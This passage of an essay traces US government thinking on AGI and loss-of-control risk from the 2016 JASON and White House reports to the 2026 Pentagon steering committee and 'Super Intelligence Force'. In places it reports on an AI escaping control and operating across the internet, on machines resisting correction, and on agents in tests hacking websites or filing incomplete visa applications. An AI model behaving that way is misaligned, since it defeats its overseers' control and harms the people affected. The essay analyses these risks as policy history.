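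JASON's scientists could not have read the larger survey, which closed on 28 June 2016, the second day of their briefings. They may also have been right that many researchers disliked what Hawking and Musk were saying. A researcher can think there is a 5% chance of catastrophe and still find a newspaper article about it uninformed. But JASON used the profession's supposed opinion as evidence about the danger itself, and a substantial minority of the profession thought the danger was real.

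### The tip bag

JASON gave a clear example of what deep learning could not do in 2016. The scientists reproduced a street scene in which software had outlined one person, worked out the pose of a second, recognised that a third was playing an accordion, and modelled a partly hidden bench. They then asked whether the second person would put money in the musician's tip bag, which no machine at the time could answer or discuss.

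A person looking at the scene would know that people sometimes pay street musicians, that the bag is for the money, and that somebody walking towards it with a hand in a pocket may be about to pay. Software can't get this knowledge from the shapes in one picture. The tip bag was therefore a good test of whether deep learning could go beyond recognising objects.

The scientists saw no "clear, bright line" between what computer vision could already do and what people thought required general intelligence. They also wrote that it was "by no means impossible" that, with a large enough set of data on human activities, deep learning could discuss the tip bag plausibly.

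This concession was a better forecast than their conclusion. Developers later trained far larger neural networks on text and pictures from the internet, covering an enormous range of human activity. JASON had listed the need for labelled data, except in special cases, as one of deep learning's limits. But a language model learns by predicting the next word in a passage, and the passage contains the right answer, so nobody has to label millions of examples by hand. By 2026, widely used AI models could look at a photograph like this and discuss sensibly whether the passer-by was going to pay.

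JASON's scientists also discussed why networks could not grow faster. Developers in 2016 typically chose a size they could train within two weeks on 8 to 16 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the calculation. If they doubled both the network and the amount of training data, they would need

2 × 2 = 4

times as much computing. The scientists wrote that hardware would have to become four times as powerful to keep within the two weeks. They expected each new generation of chip manufacturing to improve efficiency by only about 20%, compared with 180% in the past, and hoped that better chip designs would make up some of the difference.

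But a company that wants more computing power can also buy more chips. Daniels and Chang put the growth in computing power behind the largest training runs at more than 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, or about nine quadruplings (4⁹ = 262,144). JASON had noticed that the most advanced research was moving to organisations with large numbers of processors, but it did not consider how far those organisations might go if bigger networks kept working better.

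The mistake was understandable. Several years later the US government's National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence still wrote in *AI in Context* that the most capable systems lacked "commonsense reasoning". But at least one critic, Hibbard, had a better sense of where research was heading. In November 2016 he wrote that the richest technology companies were working hard on machines that could converse as well as people. He expected such machines to become constant companions and worried about how they might manipulate children who learned to talk by talking to them. He gave no technical reason to expect success soon, so JASON's scientists would have found little in his essay to change their minds.

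Answering the tip-bag question does not make a machine an AGI. The advisers had pointed out that people move the boundary whenever AI succeeds at something. But deep learning has clearly had more than a modest effect on the search for AGI, since the leading companies now pursue AGI mainly with it. The weaknesses JASON found in neural networks therefore matter for AGI as well.

JASON's policy advice does not depend entirely on its forecast. The scientists told the Pentagon to keep track of the fastest-moving areas of AI, which would have helped it notice the change. A modest budget for building AGI could also be sensible even if AGI were close, especially if it were dangerous. The advice was weaker in not suggesting what the Pentagon should do if deep learning came to handle questions that seemed to need general intelligence, which the scientists admitted might one day happen.

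### A distant date and a reason to wait

Even if the White House was right about the timing, that did not settle whether it could safely wait, and Etzioni's survey provoked a direct argument about that. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and inferred that most experts did not see superintelligence as a threat.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, published in MIT Technology Review on 2 November 2016. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey, so Etzioni had in effect counted him among those who saw no threat. Bostrom would have been counted the same way, since he thought the dates in his own survey were, if anything, too early.

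Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked only about timing, whereas Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm. More than half of the most-cited researchers who replied to Müller and Bostrom gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would have a bad or extremely bad effect. Bostrom's case depended on what a superintelligent machine might do and on how long people would need to prepare, so it did not require superintelligence to be close.

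They then asked whether people should ignore a catastrophe merely because most experts think it is more than 25 years away. By that logic, they wrote, governments should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

The comparison with climate change is useful but imperfect. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for a long time, so each year of delay in cutting emissions adds to the damage. But a year without research on controlling AI does harm only if the research takes so long that the lost year can't be made up later. Dafoe and Russell were right that a distant date for superintelligence is not enough to justify waiting, but a government deciding whether to wait would also have to know something about how long the preparation takes.

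Their other historical example was about surprise. On 11 September 1933 Lord Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist of the time, called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. One famous mistake doesn't show how often experts are wrong, and the history of AI has plenty of failed predictions that success was near. But a realistic possibility of surprise is enough to give a government a reason to prepare.

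Dafoe and Russell also answered the complaint that people who discuss the dangers of AI forget its benefits. They argued that engineers who study how a nuclear power station might melt down are not overlooking the benefits of cheap electricity, and that those benefits are no reason to stop working on preventing meltdowns.

Etzioni's short response appeared with their article. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He said the White House report had partly eased his concern about this. On the remaining disagreements he wrote that "time will tell". But learning when General AI arrives would not settle whether waiting was a reasonable decision on the evidence available in 2016.

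The two sides disagreed less than their headlines suggested. Etzioni told Inverse that dangerous AI was reasonable to think about over the next 50 or 100 years, but neither urgent nor imminent. Russell agreed that it was not imminent, but they differed over whether a problem could be urgent long before the danger arrived.

White House officials argued that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy, both because of when it was expected to arrive and because near-term measures would achieve most of what was needed.

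### Would near-term work have been enough?

There is a good deal to support this claim. Researchers can test safety ideas on existing machines, but can only speculate about future ones. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence panel recommended that government acquire more technical expertise and that society spend more on research into the fairness, security and privacy of AI. A government that followed this advice would be better placed to understand General AI whenever it came. The panel also thought that near-term design and policy decisions would have long-lasting effects on how AI developed.

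Officials could also argue that progress in AI would help people learn to control it, so slowing the technology down would delay the solution. The Stanford panel made the related point that if society treated AI mainly with fear, it might drive development underground and make safety research harder. These are serious arguments against a ban or heavy regulation, but much weaker arguments against paying more people to study control, because that would not slow AI development.

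The difficulty is that some preparation takes a long time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that researchers need 20 years to learn how to control General AI. If they start in 2016, they finish in 2036. On the straight-line estimate from Grace and colleagues' survey, the chance that General AI arrives first is about 22%. If they wait until 2026 to start, they finish in 2046:

10% + 40% × (2046 − 2025) ÷ (2061 − 2025) ≈ 33%

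Ten years of delay adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of being too late. Being too late would not necessarily mean disaster. If 5% of such cases ended in a catastrophe, roughly the median estimate in the same survey, the delay would add

11% × 5% ≈ 0.6%

to the chance of one. That is a small number in most areas of policy, but a very large one when the outcome is human extinction. The 5% is also a rough figure to use here, because respondents gave it for human-level machines in general and not for those that arrive before anyone knows how to control them. The true figure for that case could well be higher.

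If control were easy and researchers needed only two years to solve it, a government could wait for clear signs of General AI and still be ready, provided the signs appeared at least two years in advance. Near-term safety work might then be enough preparation. Officials did not say how long they expected the problem to take, so they could not show that their policy would leave enough time.

Research on current products also tends to focus on the problems those products have. A company that makes driverless cars has good reason to find out why its software fails to see a pedestrian, but little reason to study whether a machine might resist correction, because its cars can't do that. Funders who care only about current products will therefore leave gaps in the research, and those gaps are likely to be largest for dangers that appear only in very capable systems. The government's 2016 research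 plan named some of these subjects, but an unworried government was more likely to put off funding and staffing them than any other part of preparation.

A fast transition would make delay even more dangerous. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that AI would become vastly better than people at every task within two years of first surpassing them. The median answer was 10%. Müller and Bostrom got the same median for a similar question, and a median of 75% when they allowed 30 years. Most researchers therefore expected some time for correction after human-level machines appeared. But by these estimates, a government that planned to learn from those machines as they improved was accepting roughly a 10% chance of having less than two years to do so.

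Russell later described the problem as a race between building general-purpose AI and working out how to make it safe. In TIME's *Stuart Russell* (2023), he said it felt "much more likely now" that general-purpose AI would come first.

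## What did the attention of 2015 and 2016 lead to?

The reports of 2016 and 2017 had few direct results. A few people, above all Jason Matheny, kept working on the subject. Congress's researchers repeated the White House's forecast in a stronger form. By late 2026 Congress had ordered the Pentagon to plan for AGI, and the president had set up a task force on AI. Competition with China and the behaviour of new AI systems explain those steps better than what officials wrote a decade earlier.

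### What became of the recommendations

The National Science and Technology Council had told its subcommittee to watch for milestones on the way to General AI and report regularly to senior officials. The subcommittee continued after the Obama administration ended, and Michael Garris was still its co-chairman in October 2017, when analysts interviewed him for the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), a report for members of Congress that shares its title with Allen and Chan's study. But there is no known public series of milestone reports. The subcommittee may have reported privately, since the council had let it decide when to inform the public.

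The council had also hoped that companies would voluntarily report their progress. President Biden went further in October 2023 and ordered developers of the largest models to report their training runs and safety tests, though Trump revoked the order in January 2025. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 is a more likely reason for Biden's order than the council's recommendation from seven years earlier.

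Ed Felten, who had co-chaired the subcommittee that recommended more money for basic research, told a Senate hearing in December 2017 that federal funding for AI research had been "relatively flat" while the field had become much more important. So a year after the White House asked for more, Congress and the new administration had not provided much.

It is harder to tell whether the Pentagon kept its AGI research modest, as JASON had advised. The Congressional Research Service, citing a private data firm, put the department's unclassified AI spending at just over $600 million in fiscal 2016. The Pentagon's budget had no separate line for AI. The money was spread across lines with names such as "Ground Robotics" or included in the cost of larger systems, so outsiders could barely find the total for AI and had no way to work out the share for AGI.

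Most of the programmes that officials discussed in public were narrow. In April 2017 Robert Work set up Project Maven, which used software to search drone footage for hostile activity so that analysts didn't have to watch all of it. This was the sort of AI that both the Defense Science Board and JASON favoured, but Work had wanted it since at least 2015, before either group reported. DARPA was also funding a five-year effort to make AI systems explain their results. That matches JASON's advice on reliability, but DARPA had announced the effort in August 2016, five months before JASON's report came out.

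A later programme may have gone against JASON's advice. In September 2018 DARPA announced that it would spend more than $2 billion over several years on AI. This included research on common sense, which machines lacked, as JASON had shown with the example of a street scene. Whether the programme broke with the advice depends on whether this work counts as AGI research. DARPA did not call it that, and JASON itself had said that the boundary keeps moving.

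Allen and Chan's 2017 recommendation for dedicated safety organisations had little effect at first. In April 2018 the Congressional Research Service, citing a conversation with Garris, wrote that perhaps the most immediate policy concern among AI analysts was the lack of any independent body, in the Pentagon or elsewhere in the government, to develop and enforce AI safety standards. In 2022 the Pentagon made an office responsible for overseeing its use of AI, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), a report on the findings of Congress's auditors. Allen and Chan had stressed that such organisations need money and talented staff as well as a mandate.

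### How "decades" became "many decades"

The Congressional Research Service's report is the clearest documentary link to the White House's work. Its analysts wrote that experts "generally agree that it will be many decades" before anyone develops General AI, citing three pages of the White House report in a footnote. But White House officials had written only "at least decades", and one of their footnotes gave a range that began in 2030. The analysts, writing eighteen months later, cited no new evidence for their longer and firmer forecast.

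General AI gets almost no further attention in the parts of the report about combat. The analysts considered whether AI would have a minimal, evolutionary or revolutionary effect on war, and in each case they had in mind systems built for military tasks. They did mention a fear that people might "lose control of warfare". If both sides used machines that reacted faster than commanders could think, a clash might escalate before anyone could stop it. This could happen even if the machines had well-chosen goals and weren't very intelligent.

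They also repeated several of JASON's findings about deep learning, including the example of a network that mistook a panda for a gibbon. They added that a thousand copies of the same program might all make the same mistake at once, whereas soldiers make different mistakes at different times.

The analysts had interviewed Matheny in October 2017 and cited him on IARPA's research programmes and on China. He knew the argument for worrying about superintelligence better than almost anyone in government, and the interview was an obvious chance to explain it. Either he did not raise it or they did not think it belonged in a report on military AI.

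### Matheny and the commission

Matheny left IARPA in 2018. In January 2019 he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies AI and other technologies for policymakers. Daniels and Chang wrote their paper on national power at the center. The paper is explicitly linked to the Pentagon's 2016 net assessment study, but the subject that carried over was competition between states.

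Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. At least five of its 15 members had taken part in the events of 2015 and 2016. Robert Work was its vice-chairman, and Matheny was a member. Eric Horvitz, Andrew Moore and Steve Chien, three of the four witnesses before Ted Cruz's subcommittee, were also members.

With that membership, the commission could have given loss of control a prominent place. Instead, its final report of March 2021 warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, and called for more money, more skilled staff and a determined effort to stay ahead of China. Like JASON four years earlier, the commission thought the most capable systems still lacked common sense. Some of the same people served on successive bodies, but that is weak evidence that their concerns about very capable machines carried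 over. Horvitz had told the senators in 2016 that systems which might alter their own machinery deserved research, but the commission's 15 members had many other subjects to agree on.

Matheny, who had once worked at Bostrom's institute, then worked on technology and national security in Biden's White House. In July 2022 he became president of the RAND Corporation, one of the Pentagon's oldest sources of outside advice.

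### Did the American reports influence China?

China's State Council issued its plan for AI on 20 July 2017, nine months after the White House report. The plan aimed to make China the world leader in AI by 2030. The timing makes American influence plausible, as does the plan's remark that the major developed countries were issuing AI plans and policies of their own. That description fits the two White House documents of October 2016, but the plan names neither of them.

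The hint shows only that Chinese planners were watching other countries. They also had other reasons to act. AlphaGo, which had beaten Lee Sedol in 2016, beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, two months before the plan appeared, and Chinese technology companies were already investing heavily. A historian would need drafts of the plan, or testimony from the people who wrote it, to show that the American reports changed it.

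Influence in the opposite direction, from China to the United States, is much better documented. The Congressional Research Service mentioned the Chinese plan in the second sentence of its report's introduction, as a reason for Congress to pay attention to military AI. Cruz had worried in 2016 about losing the American lead, and after July 2017 anyone who shared that worry could cite a Chinese government plan with a target date.

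### RAND's five problems

On 25 March 2025 a RAND vice-president, Jim Mitre, gave evidence on AGI to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the Senate Armed Services Committee. (The MITRE Corporation, which administered JASON, has nothing to do with him.) Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, began with a hypothetical announcement. A leading company says that its next model can do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human ones. What would the government do? He then described five ways in which AGI might cause trouble:

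- A country that gets it first might gain a "wonder weapon", such as the ability to find and exploit weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences so well that one strike would be decisive.
- As armed forces adopted it widely, it could upset the balance of power, for example by favouring large numbers of weapons over precise ones.
- It might teach people without expertise how to make dangerous weapons.
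- It might act with enough independence to count as an actor on the world stage in its own right. Mitre imagined a system with advanced programming skills that could "break out of the box" and operate across the internet.
- The race to build it could make the world less stable, and might start the conflict that each side hoped to deter.

American officials had set aside the fourth problem in 2016, and Cruz had raised it with a joke about Skynet. Mitre listed it without apology as a national security problem, alongside wonder weapons and arms races. He also recommended that the government prepare plans for several contingencies, including "a loss of control scenario". Officials can write such a plan without agreeing on how likely the event is, as they do for pandemics and reactor accidents.

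In this summary, Mitre concentrated on what a machine could do if it broke out. Like most of the people who had briefed governments before him, he did not explain why it might break out. Three of his five problems were about rivalry between states, and he also recommended looking for ways AGI could give the American military a great advantage. A government that followed this advice energetically might worsen the race he had warned about.

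Matheny probably had something to do with RAND's interest in the subject, since he led RAND and had known the subject since his time in Oxford. But by 2025 several of the largest technology companies said openly that they were trying to build AGI, and any research organisation that advised the Pentagon would have had reason to study it, so it would be a mistake to attribute the testimony to a briefing in 2015.

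### A committee to plan for AGI

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre. Four months later, in a bill dated 31 July, Rounds (2025) proposed that the secretary of defense set up an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" by 1 April 2026. Congress put a version of the idea into its annual defence act, which became law on 18 December. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) created a committee with a vaguer name, the "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", and the same deadline.

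AGI disappeared from the title but not from the committee's duties. Its members must:

- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence";
- analyse which technologies could lead to AGI, over several periods of time;
- assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and how to defend against their use of it;
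- work out how people would keep the ability to override such systems.

The deputy secretary of defense and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, and the second-ranking officers of the armed services sit on it. The committee must meet at least every three months. The deputy secretary must send Congress a report by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part.

This comes close to the White House's 2016 recommendation to track milestones in both American and foreign research, but the section doesn't mention that proposal, and the nine years between them make a direct connection unlikely. Congress has also reversed the approach of JASON's scientists, who had treated AGI as a minor part of the Pentagon's research, by making it a planning subject for people who control budgets and forces.

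The law is weaker on loss of control. It requires guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical". The threat analysis it requires concerns adversaries who use AI. The passage on overriding a system assumes that suitable controls exist or can be designed, but Russell and colleagues had wanted researchers to study whether that was so. The whole section expires at the end of 2027, well before most of the dates in the 2016 expert surveys.

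In March 2026, a month before the deadline, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, with suggestions for the committee. He asked whether AI might become so good at AI research that its abilities would grow very rapidly, and whether this could give one country a lasting lead (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). These questions match the first step of Bostrom's argument, which includes the possibility that a single project could leave its rivals behind. White House officials had mentioned the same idea in a footnote, but doubted it.

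Banks also wanted to know how the United States could detect a secret Chinese AI project from its use of electricity, cooling and chips. Bill Hibbard had proposed worldwide monitoring of powerful AI systems in 2016, when the idea seemed eccentric, but he wanted to protect the public from such systems no matter who built them. Banks was asking about China's, and did not suggest that the committee study what would happen if an American system improved itself and its makers lost control of it.

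It is unclear whether the Pentagon set up the committee on time. Some members of Congress already wanted the Pentagon to do more. In June 2026 Harrigan, a Republican congressman from North Carolina, proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" within the Pentagon (Harrigan 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). Its staff would run war games about AGI, as Allen and Chan had suggested for AI in general, and write plans for responding to a crisis. Generals and admirals would take courses covering AI safety, alignment and control. Harrigan defined AGI as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide range of fields, including self-improvement.

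His amendment includes a study of whether the Pentagon should run its own secure project to build AGI. A decade earlier, Stephen Welby's staff had wanted to develop the science for AGI, and JASON had advised against spending much on it. The amendment is only a proposal, and negotiators were still working on the final act when Defense Daily reported on their progress in *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*.

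The Pentagon's leaders spoke about AI much as Work had in 2015, but with more urgency. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now called the Defense Department, described AI's transformation of warfare as "a race". In September the department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, responded to calls to slow AI down. Dario Amodei, who had written about the cleaning robot in 2016 and now ran the AI company Anthropic, had just asked for a slower pace, and Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to pause advanced development. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*, Stanley conceded there were risks but said "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

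### Super intelligence by executive order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, he had used the phrase a week earlier at the United Nations, where he complained that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. According to the order, whose full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

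The order defines super intelligence as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, which could easily mislead a reader who searches American documents for the word. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* gives the legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. That definition probably covers the network that mistook a panda for a gibbon. The order doesn't concern superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, at least until Congress adopts a new definition. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose one.

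The new name spread quickly. In November the Pentagon renamed its chief AI office but said the office's mission had not changed, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Terrill's *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (2026) reported that some experts considered the term more aspirational than accurate. The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force that month. Its job, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches 'Super Intelligence' Task Force Because Apparently We're Still Doing This*, is to stop foreign governments and fraudsters from misusing American AI. Few officials in 2016 would use the word superintelligence about a real policy, but ten years later they had to use it about all of them, so an official worried about Bostrom's problem has no separate name for it.

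### The accord and the task force

Before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in late September, MeriTalk reported that he and Trump would probably discuss AI safety. Sanders wanted them to negotiate an international pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. This went much further than Nate Soares's 2016 request that the White House encourage developers in different countries to work together to make a race less likely. Trump argued that China would benefit from American restrictions on AI.

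At home, Trump took two steps that autumn beyond the change of name. On the day of the renaming order, the White House presented an accord with leading AI companies. The companies agreed to voluntary safety principles, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*. Trump called the principles "morally binding", but no court can enforce them. The vice-president, JD Vance, praised the administration's preference for working with the companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. The White House of 2016 had also relied on companies' goodwill, but it had asked them only to keep it informed of their progress.

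On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. James Clapper, who held Clayton's post in 2016, gave AI one sentence in his spoken statement to the Senate that year. Emil Michael, one of the Force's vice-chairmen, runs the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which commissioned JASON's study when Welby was in charge. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's report will cover subjects including cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the danger of regulating too much.

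RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on a conservative site, reports that at its first meeting the Force asked the president's council of science advisers to examine three areas of risk. Two of them, attacks on computer systems and infrastructure and the misuse of biology, were familiar from 2016. The third was "model control and accountability". The Pentagon had earlier asked JASON's scientists about control, but they left it out of their answer.

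In an interview on 17 October, which MeriTalk summarises, Clayton explained this by citing what AI agents had done that summer, not the older reports. In one episode, agents from Anthropic sent incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. He wanted a system for reporting such incidents and was considering whether to make it compulsory. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of systems that hack websites.

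That is a liability rule, and it would apply whether a machine misbehaved because of a bug, a careless instruction or a goal of its own. It gives developers a strong reason to prevent failures they could pay for. It would do much less to prevent a failure too large for anyone to pay for, which was the kind Beckstead and Ord had raised with the British government in 2014.

Democrats doubted that the Force would achieve much. Representative Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy with authority from Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it was a public-relations exercise. Their party won both houses in November, so it will control Congress when the Force reports, around the start of February 2027. The Pentagon's report on AGI is due at almost the same time.
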